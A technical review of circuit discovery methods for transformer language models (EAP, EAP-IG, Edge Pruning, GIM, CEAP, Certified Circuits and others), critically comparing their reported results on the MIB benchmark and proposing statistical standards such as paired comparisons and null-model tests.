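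The IOI experiments of Zhang and colleagues give some independent support to the claim about size. Edge Pruning's circuits were smaller than ACDC's. They were also more faithful than ACDC's under the ablation Edge Pruning trains with, but less faithful when averages replaced the corrupted signals.

MIB doesn't test Edge Pruning by itself, but one entry in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe starts Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores, with results for three columns. Its CPR is higher than that of EAP-IG-inputs in two columns and equal in the other, while its CMD is equal in two and 0.01 better in the other. Training a mask can therefore improve slightly on EAP-IG's scores, but these results don't show how well Edge Pruning does from a random start. Uniform Gradient Sampling, the mask method among MIB's own baselines, has a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in both GPT-2 small and Qwen, about the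 same as EAP-IG-inputs. On MCQA in Qwen it is clearly worse, with a CMD of 0.20 compared with 0.08 for EAP-IG.

Edge Pruning's advantage should be largest in very small circuits, because it trains all the edges together towards a target size. CPR and CMD give these circuits little weight. For now, the claim holds on one measure, the number of edges needed on IOI in GPT-2 small under corrupted signals. Nobody has shown that it holds across MIB's models and tasks.

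### The gain in speed

None of these disputes affects EAP's speed advantage over ACDC. Bhaskar and colleagues timed both methods on 200 prompts and found EAP more than 850 times as fast.

The exact factor depends on the code. Miller and colleagues wrote a much faster version of ACDC. Bayat Makou and colleagues used it and needed between 80 seconds and three and a half hours per circuit, but they also limited the search to 64 to 256 prompts, with the fewest for the largest model. Senthil Kumar's ACDC runs took 3.4–5.9 hours on graphs of at most 3,537 edges. Faster code shortens each test, but the number of tests still grows with the graph.

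With the five steps that MIB uses, EAP-IG-inputs takes about five times as much compute as EAP, and EAP-IG-activations takes about 60 times as much in a model with 12 layers. Both versions remain practical in models where exact patching isn't. MIB has results for EAP and both versions of EAP-IG on Llama-3.1 8B, but none for exact patching on any model larger than Qwen-2.5 0.5B.

EAP's extra speed also helps measure reliability, because EAP can repeat its search on hundreds of samples of prompts in the time ACDC takes to find one circuit.

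## Improvements claimed since 2025

Most methods published since 2025 start from EAP-IG or Edge Pruning. Some reuse existing edge scores more cleverly, and others compute new ones. A few instead aim to find circuits that change less from run to run.

### The 2025 shared task

Arad and colleagues report that three teams entered eight circuit discovery methods in the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition on MIB. The organisers scored the circuits on private test prompts.

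*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* describes Mondorf and colleagues' entry, which combines existing methods in three ways. The parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations. The sequential ensemble trains Edge Pruning's edge masks as usual but starts them from the EAP-IG-inputs scores. The hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores with equal weights. If the four methods made unrelated errors of the same size, averaging would halve the error. The real gain is probably smaller, since three of the four use nearly the same formula.

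Nikankin and colleagues, whose *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper has the same main title, keep EAP-IG's scores and change how they select edges. They noticed that an edge's score can be positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another. Over ten samples, this happened to 9.1% of edges for IOI in GPT-2 small and 6.5% for MCQA in Qwen. They therefore resample the training prompts n times, usually ten, and compute an interval for each edge:

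mean score ± 1.96 · s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the edge's score across the resamples. An edge stays only if its whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on one side of zero.

Dividing by √n makes this filter too lenient. The spread between bootstrap resamples already estimates the error in the score, and adding resamples should make that estimate more precise without shrinking the error. Suppose an edge has a mean score of 0.10 and s is 0.12. The usual bootstrap interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.34, so the sign is uncertain. With ten resamples, the formula gives 0.03 to 0.17, and the edge can pass. With enough resamples, almost any edge whose mean is beyond the threshold would pass.

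Their second change reserves a minimum share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and fills the rest by absolute score. The third replaces greedy selection with integer programming. When they combined the two, minimum shares from 0.6 to 0.9 gave exactly the same CMD as no minimum, while a minimum of 0.3 changed the CMD in five of six columns. The lower minimum should not have changed the CMD when the higher ones didn't, because it can't rule out any circuit that they allow. The solver may have stopped before it found the best circuit, or the code may apply the share differently from the formula.

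### Reading the shared task's tables

The table gives the private test scores for EAP-IG-inputs, the hybrid ensemble and the edge selection entry. The hybrid has scores in only three of MIB's 11 columns, and edge selection in nine. Arad and colleagues say the gaps may simply reflect limited memory or computing time before the deadline.

| Task and model | CPR: EAP-IG-inputs | CPR: hybrid | CPR: edge selection | CMD: EAP-IG-inputs | CMD: hybrid | CMD: edge selection |
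|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 1.85 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.63 | 1.88 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 3.20 | – | 3.01 | 0.04 | – | 0.04 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 2.08 | – | 2.39 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.99 | – | 1.04 | 0.00 | – | 0.01 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
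| MCQA, Gemma-2 2B | 1.64 | – | 1.70 | 0.06 | – | 0.07 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 8B | 1.05 | – | 1.22 | 0.14 | – | 0.45 |
| ARC easy, Gemma-2 2B | 1.53 | – | 1.63 | 0.04 | – | 0.03 |

Mondorf and colleagues conclude that the hybrid has the highest CPR and the lowest CMD on both leaderboards. The private scores support this for CPR, although the parallel ensemble ties with it on IOI in Qwen. The hybrid has the lowest CMD only on MCQA, and its average CMD over the three columns is 0.03, the same as plain EAP-IG-activations.

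The hybrid's lead in CPR over EAP-IG-inputs is 0.58 on IOI in GPT-2 small but only 0.03 on MCQA. The MCQA test set has just 50 questions, and the tables have no error bars. When Nikankin and colleagues changed only the number of bootstrap resamples for MCQA in Qwen, from 5 to 10 to 15, the CPR on the validation questions fell from 1.39 to 1.25 to 1.08. A lead of 0.03 on this task is therefore no evidence of a better method. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the same change moved the CPR by only 0.04, so the lead of 0.58 is probably real.

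Averaging can also lower the score. On MCQA, the parallel ensemble has a CPR of 0.79, compared with 1.16 for EAP-IG-inputs alone, because the other two methods it averages do badly on this task.

The edge selection entry beats EAP-IG-inputs on CPR in seven of nine columns. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win at least seven of nine independent comparisons about 18% of the time. On CMD, edge selection wins three columns, ties three and loses three. Five of the six differences are 0.01, the smallest that scores rounded to two decimals can show. The sixth is a clear loss for edge selection, 0.45 against 0.14 on MCQA in Llama. Arad and colleagues nevertheless describe the entry's CMD scores as especially strong.

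In a more controlled comparison, Nikankin and colleagues ran greedy selection themselves and tested both versions on the public test prompts, with different combinations of their changes for CPR and CMD. Each score improved in four of six columns. Average CPR rose from 2.54 to 2.56, but average CMD got slightly worse, from 0.075 to 0.077. The average gain from better selection is therefore close to zero.

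The bootstrap filter shows why one method can score well on CPR and poorly on CMD. On the validation prompts, using the filter alone raised CPR in all six columns but worsened CMD in four. For IOI in Qwen, CMD worsened from 0.03 to 0.28.

A third entry shows the risk of testing only on GPT-2 small. Brunello and colleagues score whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their method reaches a CPR of 2.24 on IOI in GPT-2 small, better than EAP-IG-inputs, but only 0.35 on the same task in Qwen, barely above the 0.25 of circuits that recover nothing.

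### Did the baselines use the same test prompts?

These comparisons are fair only if the baselines and entries were tested on the same prompts. Arad and colleagues state that all scores come from the private test set. For IOI, this set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

But Edin and colleagues describe their test set as the public one, and their CPR scores for the baselines (EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and exact patching) match those of Arad and colleagues to two decimals in all 36 cells. Two different sets of prompts would almost never give that many identical scores, so one of the test set labels is probably wrong for these rows.

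The private label fits the other evidence better. On the public prompts, Nikankin and colleagues got a CPR of 2.49 for plain EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with the 1.85 in the table. Their own method dropped by a similar proportion, from 2.51 on the public prompts to 1.89 on the private ones. On IOI in the other two models they tested, the published EAP-IG score is also lower than their public one, by 28% in Qwen and 43% in Gemma, and their own method dropped by 32% and 45%. So the baselines and the entries in the shared task were probably scored on the same private prompts. This would be good for the shared task, but it makes the comparison in Edin and colleagues' paper harder to interpret.

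### GIM and the effects of joint changes

Edin and colleagues propose Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to handle components that compensate for each other. Suppose an attention head splits all its attention equally between two words that carry the same information. If we block the head from attending to either word, its attention shifts to the other and the output stays the same. Blocking both removes the information. If we tested only one change at a time, we would conclude that neither word matters.

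Gradients have the same problem. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the head's attention weights, and let g₁, g₂ and so on measure how much the output would gain from more weight on each word. The gradient for the attention score of word j is

sⱼ · Σ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

where the sum runs over the other words. If the two attended words are equally useful, their difference is zero. The third word is less useful, but its weight is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing. The total gradient almost vanishes.

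GIM makes three changes to the backward pass. First, it flattens the attention weights, which gives words with low weights more influence on the gradient. For example, when three words have attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, the third word's weight rises from 0.9% to 6.3% at the setting GIM uses. Second, it treats the scaling factor in each normalization layer as a constant, so that a component doesn't look unimportant just because the layer would compensate for its removal by rescaling the others.

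Third, it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input. Suppose the model multiplies an input of 3 by 4 and by 5, then multiplies the results, 12 and 15, to get 180. Setting the input to zero would change the output by 180, but the gradient method counts that change once through each factor and estimates 360. Halving the gradient corrects this.

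With these changes, GIM scores edges as EAP does. Edin and colleagues report a higher CPR for GIM than for EAP-IG-inputs in all 11 MIB columns, by 0.10 to 1.31, with averages of 2.13 and 1.56. They describe GIM's CMD as comparable to EAP-IG's. They give one score per column, without error bars. They chose GIM's one tuned setting on other tasks, so the result doesn't come from trying many settings on MIB.

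GIM's scores may come from the public test prompts and the baselines' scores from the private ones, in which case the two aren't comparable. Nikankin and colleagues ran plain EAP-IG on the public prompts, which provides another baseline for six columns.

| Task and model | CPR: EAP-IG-inputs in the GIM paper | CPR: GIM | CPR: EAP-IG, run by Nikankin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.49 |
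| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.63 | 2.02 | 2.27 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 3.20 | 3.54 | 5.62 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.16 | 2.47 | 1.06 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 2B | 1.64 | 2.52 | 1.88 |
| ARC easy, Gemma-2 2B | 1.53 | 2.36 | 1.91 |

GIM scores worse than this baseline in all three IOI columns and better in the other three. The two EAP-IG runs may also differ in their settings, so this doesn't show that GIM is worse on IOI, but its advantage there depends on which run it is compared with. Its lead on the question-answering tasks is large against both runs. Running GIM and EAP-IG with the same code on the same prompts would settle the matter and take little compute, since both are fast.

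It is also unclear which of GIM's three changes help. Edin and colleagues removed them one at a time, but only on a related problem, scoring the importance of input words. For yes-or-no questions, the average score over five models was 0.66 with all three changes, 0.66 without the flattened attention, 0.47 without the constant scaling, and 0.31 without the halving. The flattened attention is the new idea, and it helped a little on a second measure. The other two changes provided most of the benefit in this test and come from earlier work by other teams.

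The only outside test of GIM is in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), which measured how closely several methods estimate the effect of patching a single attention head. GIM was significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching, the one-gradient method behind EAP, on 12 of 13 tasks. Zhang and Wang point out that this doesn't invalidate GIM for its intended use. GIM is designed to estimate what happens when several things change together, so it is expected to be wrong about single changes.

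### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang's own method tries to estimate single effects more accurately. To attribution patching's product of slope and distance, they add a term for the curve:

effect ≈ g · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the signal, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. If the output is the square of a signal that moves from 1 to 3, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the first term is 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is 2, so the second term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, and the two terms add up to the true effect of 8. In a real model H is very large, but the method needs only its product with δ, which one extra backward pass can compute.

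A single correction can't fix the failure that motivated EAP-IG, because both the slope and the curvature are zero where the output is flat around the clean signal. A multi-step version handles this by dividing the change into smaller steps and correcting each one.

Zhang and Wang compared the methods on 14 combinations of task and model. They measured the error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had an error of 18.1%, one correction reduced it to 12.0%, and five steps reduced it to 3.0%. For IOI in Pythia-410M, one correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps reduced it to 18.0%.

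The paper's text reports that a single correction reduces the error on attention heads by 72–90%, but in its main table the reduction exceeds 62% in only one of the 14 combinations. On questions about facts, errors of 32% to 64% remain even after five steps.

The fairest comparison is with integrated gradients given the same compute. The multi-step version did better on two of nine tasks and tied on the other seven. Zhang and Wang test these differences statistically by resampling the evaluation prompts, which most papers in this area don't do. They also argue that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion parameters, but this estimate is for their version, which handles each head separately. EAP-IG scores all edges together, so it remains practical at that size.

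Better estimates of single effects helped to find the heads that exact patching ranks highest. For Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the overlap in the top five rose from 70.1% to 83.2%. For IOI, the correction raised the share of the 20 heads found from 95% to 100%. Zhang and Wang also report improvements in MIB's faithfulness scores. But accurate estimates of single effects don't guarantee good circuits, since exact patching itself did poorly on IOI in Qwen.

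Two other scoring methods from 2025 are harder to assess. RelP (relevance patching), by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, replaces the ordinary gradient with rules for dividing the output among a model's components, layer by layer. EAP-GP, by Lin Zhang and colleagues, changes the path between the corrupted and clean inputs to avoid places where the gradient is nearly flat. Zhang and Wang credit both with more faithful circuits but test neither, and neither appears in the MIB tables of Arad and colleagues or Edin and colleagues. Li and Subramani found little overlap between the circuits from RelP and EAP-IG, but that doesn't establish which method is better.

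### A shortcut to Edge Pruning

Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) try to make Edge Pruning faster in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They first run EAP and discard only the edges with very low scores. They then run Edge Pruning on the remaining edges, starting from the EAP scores. This is close to Mondorf and colleagues' sequential ensemble, except that it removes some edges before training.

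Gu and colleagues tested the method on IOI in GPT-2 small, with circuits that keep about 6% of the edges.

| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | – | 4 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 |
| EAP, then Edge Pruning | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 |

The combined method took 46% less time than Edge Pruning, with slightly lower accuracy. It also kept four attention heads from the hand-made circuit that EAP had dropped. These S-inhibition heads stop later heads from selecting the repeated name. Their individual scores are low, so they remain only if the first cut keeps many components.

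The time saving is large enough to be credible. The accuracy comparison is weaker, because the table gives only one result per method and Edge Pruning's results depend on the seed. The baseline also looks low. Chen and colleagues' Edge Pruning circuits for IOI were about 97% accurate with a quarter as many edges, though the two papers may measure accuracy differently. If Gu and colleagues' baseline hadn't finished training, the comparison would overstate the benefit of a faster start.

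### Why stability isn't enough

The remaining methods are claimed to produce circuits that stay the same when the prompts or seeds change. Stability alone is easy to achieve. A method that ignores the prompts and always returns the same 300 edges has a Jaccard index of 1 in every rerun, but its circuits are worthless. The problem would be less obvious in a method that ranked edges by the size of their signals. It would probably give similar circuits on almost any text, because some components are highly active whatever the task.

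A stable method also has to find circuits that work at the same size as other methods' circuits, and its circuits should differ between tasks that use different mechanisms. The heads and blocks that Li and Subramani found would not meet the second requirement, because they recurred on nearly every prompt but were hardly specific to any task.

### CEAP

Wu and colleagues designed CEAP in response to the finding that EAP-IG's circuits change when the prompts are resampled. It changes one detail of EAP-IG's formula. Let aₖ be the signal on an edge when the input is k steps of the way from corrupted to clean, out of m steps, and let gₖ be the gradient of the task measure at that point. The two scores are

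EAP-IG score = (aₘ − a₀) · (g₀ + g₁ + … + gₘ₋₁) / m

CEAP score = g₀ · (a₁ − a₀) + g₁ · (a₂ − a₁) + … + gₘ₋₁ · (aₘ − aₘ₋₁)

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, as if the signal moved equally far in each step, while CEAP weights each gradient by how far the signal moved in that step. Suppose a signal goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 0, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 1. The output changes by 0.1. CEAP gives 0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, while EAP-IG gives 1 × (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5.

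CEAP estimates a quantity called conductance. Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by the size of their effects, and that integrated gradients may not. Transformers add many signals together but also combine them in other ways, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what to require of an attribution method in those cases.

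To test stability, the CEAP paper drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, found a circuit for each set, and averaged the Jaccard index over the six pairs of circuits. The test covered IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at several circuit sizes and separately for each template. CEAP's overlap was higher than EAP-IG's or about the same, which is a more modest result than the substantial reduction in variance claimed in the abstract.

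There are also only four samples, and the six pairs aren't independent because each circuit appears in three of them. The pattern across models and templates is more convincing than any single comparison. CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, so its extra stability doesn't come from picking irrelevant edges. CEAP takes about as much compute as EAP-IG, so it is a reasonable replacement even if the gain is small.

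### Gradients without corrupted prompts

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Spectral Circuit Analysis, which finds components without corrupted prompts. The method writes each of 100 task examples in five ways, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and averages each example's gradients over the five wordings. For each layer's attention heads, and separately for its MLP block, a singular value decomposition then finds the few directions that account for 95% of the variation between examples. A component scores highly if these directions involve many of its weights and if the gradients in its part of the layer point the same way across examples.

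The team found the method comparable to or better than the EAP family on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The test ranks attention heads and measures how quickly performance falls when the top-ranked heads receive corrupted signals. On IOI, the method's top ten heads all belong to the hand-made circuit, but so do EAP-IG's. Only the random baseline was run with multiple seeds, so small differences between the curves mean little.

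The team calls the method consistent across wordings, but the main results measure how good the rankings are rather than how much they change with new paraphrases. Averaging over five wordings should make the ranking more stable, but it could hide real differences between the circuits for different wordings.

The method finds different components for different tasks. The team ran it on all twelve tasks and sorted components by how many tasks they helped. Nine components helped on every task. The team classified two heads as specific to comparing numbers, and these raised the logit difference on the two number tasks by 0.32 and 0.40. But they also lowered it by 0.50 on IOI, an effect the paper's table marks as significant, so they are less specific to comparing numbers than the team's classification implies.

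### Certified Circuits

*Certified Circuits* uses its 1,000 runs on randomly thinned datasets to give a mathematical guarantee of stability. The method certifies a component as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a set share of the runs, such as 95%, and as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than that share. It leaves any other component undecided and drops it. Adding, removing or replacing up to r examples is guaranteed not to change the certified decisions, where r depends on the required share and the probability of deleting each example.

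In the test with 40 seeds on image classifiers, the mean Jaccard index was 0.973. But the seeds change only which examples each run deletes, and the images stay the same. The index therefore measures how much an average over 1,000 runs varies when repeated, and such an average should hardly vary. The index can't be compared with the overlap between circuits from new prompts.

The paper has better evidence that the method is useful. Certified image circuits were more accurate than ordinary ones, including on unusual pictures, and usually smaller. They also did better than circuits chosen by majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, so the strict threshold improves the circuits more than averaging alone does.

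For language, the paper applies the method to EAP-IG in GPT-2 small. Certified circuits matched EAP-IG's accuracy of 100% with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. But the certified version had nine combinations of settings for each task, and ties in accuracy went to the smallest circuit, so some of the reduction could come from this selection. The paper also doesn't test the language circuits with different seeds.

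The guarantee can even be too strong. For Greater-Than, the paper certifies a circuit against 50 changes to a set of 100 prompts. Suppose we certify a circuit for subject-verb agreement with the same settings and another 100 prompts. Replacing 50 prompts in either set can produce the same mixed set, with 50 prompts from each task, so both guarantees apply to it. If an edge were certified as inside one circuit but outside the other, the circuit found on the mixed set would have to both include and exclude that edge. The two certified circuits can therefore differ only in edges that the method leaves undecided for at least one task, however different the tasks are.

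The settings help explain this. The Greater-Than guarantee requires deleting each prompt with a probability of 99%, so a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs keep none. An edge must appear in more than 90% of runs to be certified. If the empty runs count, every certified edge must appear in most of the empty runs, where EAP-IG would be choosing it without any data. If the code skips the empty runs, the proof no longer applies to the procedure as written. A smaller guarantee, with more prompts left in each run, would be weaker evidence of stability but would tell us more about the task.

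### The claims side by side

In the table, a test by another team means that people outside the original group ran the method. The shared task's private scoring is independent, but it reran only the evaluation, not the search.

| Claim | Evidence | Test by another team | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid ensemble beats EAP-IG | Higher CPR in 3 of 3 columns, lower CMD in 1 | None found; organisers scored the circuits | Likely for CPR on IOI, unproven elsewhere |
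| Better edge selection beats greedy selection | CPR and CMD each better in 4 of 6 columns in the controlled comparison | None found; organisers scored the circuits | Little or no average gain |
| GIM beats EAP-IG | Higher CPR in 11 of 11 columns, similar CMD | One, on single heads, which GIM doesn't aim to estimate | Promising on question answering, uncertain on IOI |
| RelP and EAP-GP improve on EAP | No scores in either MIB table discussed here | RelP used by Li and Subramani, but not to rank methods | Open |
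| EAP before Edge Pruning saves time | 46% less time on one task in one model | None found; a similar ensemble did well in the shared task | Saving likely, equal quality unproven |
| Second-order correction improves attribution patching | Lower error in most of 14 combinations, with statistical tests | None found | Holds for single effects, mostly ties with integrated gradients |
| CEAP is more stable than EAP-IG | Overlap higher or equal across four models and three tasks | None found | Plausible, modest gain |
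| Certified Circuits are stable and smaller | Mean overlap of 0.973 on images; 38–75% fewer edges on three language tasks | None found | Useful on images, weaker evidence on language |
| Spectral Circuit Analysis is consistent without corrupted prompts | Rankings similar to or better than EAP's on 12 tasks | None found | Competitive rankings, consistency unproven |

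## What a comparable claim must report

Most of the recent claims rest on one score per method in each column of a table. To judge a lead of 0.05, a reader also needs to know how much that lead would change in a rerun and which choice would cause the change.

### Prompts, seeds and tasks

The lead of one method over another varies for several reasons at once. It depends on the task, on the prompts drawn for that task and, for some methods, on the seed. Suppose a researcher averages the lead over T tasks, with R runs per task, and uses new prompts and a new seed for each run. If these sources act independently, then

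variance of the average lead = V(task) / T + (V(prompts) + V(seed)) / (T · R)

where each V is the variance that one source adds to a single run. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured lead and the true one. The next table assumes invented standard deviations of 0.06 for tasks, 0.03 for prompts and 0.04 for seeds.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error of the lead |
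|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.020 |

Ten runs spread over ten tasks give a much better estimate than a hundred runs on one task, because extra runs on the same task don't shrink the first term. If a paper only claims a lead on IOI in GPT-2 small, that term disappears and a hundred runs reduce the error to 0.005. The problem is with papers that measure the lead on IOI but claim that the method is better in general.

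Tasks are easy to overcount. MIB's 11 columns cover only five tasks, and four of the columns are IOI. A single task can also include several distinct versions, and adding thousands of prompts from one version would not show how a circuit performs on the others. In an appendix, Rai and colleagues test plain EAP on versions of IOI in GPT-2 small, using circuits with 5% of the edges. The circuit for ordinary two-person sentences has a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on sentences with filler and −0.62 on sentences with three people.

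To separate the effect of prompts from that of seeds, a researcher can draw several prompt sets and run five new seeds on each. The variance within a prompt set then estimates V(seed), and the variance between the sets' averages estimates V(prompts) + V(seed) / 5. With the numbers above, those would be 0.0016 and 0.00122, and subtracting a fifth of the first from the second gives V(prompts) = 0.0009, the square of 0.03. Comparing V(seed) and V(prompts) shows where to use the remaining compute.

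### The same prompts for both methods

Some prompt sets are harder than others for every method. If two methods run on the same sets, subtracting one score from the other cancels out this difficulty. In this invented example, two methods each find and test a circuit on eight independently drawn prompt sets.

| Prompt set | Old method | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
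| 2 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation | 0.095 | 0.087 | 0.013 |

The paired analysis uses only the last column. Its standard error is 0.013 / √8, or about 0.005. The resulting 95% confidence interval, 0.039 to 0.061, excludes zero, so this task shows a clear gain.

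Suppose the same sixteen scores came from two papers, each with its own prompt sets. Nobody could pair the scores by prompt set, so the standard error would be √((0.095² + 0.087²) / 8), or about 0.046. The interval would run from −0.05 to 0.15, so the same gain of 0.05 could easily be noise. The two papers would need almost 100 times as many prompt sets to match the precision of the paired analysis.

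The example favors pairing because its two columns are almost perfectly correlated. When two methods have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ) with pairing and 2σ² without it, so a correlation of 0.5 would only halve the variance. Pairing also doesn't reduce the variance from seeds, since seed 3 in Edge Pruning has nothing in common with seed 3 in DiscoGP.

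When the runs are bootstrap resamples of a single prompt set, dividing the standard deviation by √n would make the result look too certain, as it did in Nikankin and colleagues' edge filter. The researcher can instead run both methods on each resample and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences between them.

MIB tests all methods on the same private prompts, so readers could at least pair results by test prompt if the organisers published each circuit's result on each prompt. This would take no extra runs.

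### Settings tried and settings reported

Trying many settings raises the best score even if none of them helps. Suppose nine settings are equally good, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest score will be about 0.03 too high on average. A paper that tunes its own method this way, and runs the baseline once with default settings, would report an average lead of about 0.03 even if the two methods were equally good.

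To avoid inflating a score by tuning on the test prompts, researchers can choose the setting on one set of prompts and score it once on another, giving the baseline the same number of tries. MIB's hidden test set enforces this separation as long as entrants can't submit many versions and keep the best.

Significance tests have the same problem. If two methods are equally good, comparing them at the 5% level on 20 independent tasks gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, including any that were run but not reported. With 20 tests, each would need a p-value below 0.0025.

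Trying several settings is good practice when the paper reports all of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their transfer test with a looser and a stricter ACDC threshold, which changed the circuits' sizes by a factor of two to three. The circuits' success on other words changed by at most 5.5 percentage points, so their conclusion about transfer doesn't depend on picking a favorable threshold.

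Barez and colleagues propose measuring this kind of sensitivity as the highest score minus the lowest, divided by the average. This gives teams an incentive to test fewer settings. The range can only grow as a team tries more, so a team that tries thirty will usually look less robust than one that tries three. Publishing the score for each setting avoids this problem.

### Random circuits of the same size

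A circuit should at least beat a random one with the same number of edges. But edges picked independently rarely connect the input to the output, so almost any circuit beats a random one built this way. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use a better control. They combine random paths from the input to the output until the circuit is large enough, so every edge is part of a complete path.

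The tests covered six circuits that earlier papers had used to grade discovery methods. Two come from compiled transformers. Two more come from toy transformers: the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit, which completes variable names in Python documentation. The last two are the IOI and Greater-Than circuits, which researchers found by hand in GPT-2 small.

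Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts (40–60%).
- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, the team adds a random path to the circuit and removes an edge from that path. A Bonferroni correction allows for the number of edges tested.

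| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The minimality failures matter most for comparing methods. About half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. Conmy and colleagues and Syed and colleagues scored methods against hand-made circuits like these, so a method could score lower for leaving out an unnecessary edge.

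Passing a strict test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the circuit passes unless the data show a violation, and a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit outperforms the full model but not by how much, so a circuit that is far too confident on half of the prompts and far too hesitant on the other half would pass.

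The known circuits did much better in the comparison with random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Removing a random tenth of the edges will usually break something important, so this result is less surprising than it sounds, but it does rule out luck as the explanation for the known circuits' faithfulness.

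When the ablation used corrupted values, removing only the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This didn't happen when the ablation used zeros. A plausible reason is that some of the remaining edges work against the right answer, so the output shifts past neutral and favors a wrong answer. A large drop after removal is poor evidence for a circuit unless the paper reports which ablation it used.

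### The dead salmon test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should likewise run their whole analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism they are looking for.

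Such a system is called a null model. It can be the same network with random weights, with one block reset, or at an early stage of training. Shuffling the labels in the data is another option. If a researcher runs the method on B null models, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are just enough for the usual 5% threshold.

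The paper's own experiments use probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal signals. Probes for whether a film review is positive did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes on BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks. These results show how misleading a comparison with guessing can be, but they don't show how often circuit discovery fails a comparison with random networks.

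Random weights are an awkward null baseline for circuits. A randomly initialised GPT-2 gives Mary and John nearly equal probability, so the faithfulness ratio could be almost anything. Shuffled labels seem more useful. Marking "John" as the right answer on a random half of the IOI prompts leaves no consistent behaviour to explain. A method that still returns mostly the same components is probably finding ones that are active on any text, like the heads and MLP blocks that Li and Subramani found on nearly every prompt.

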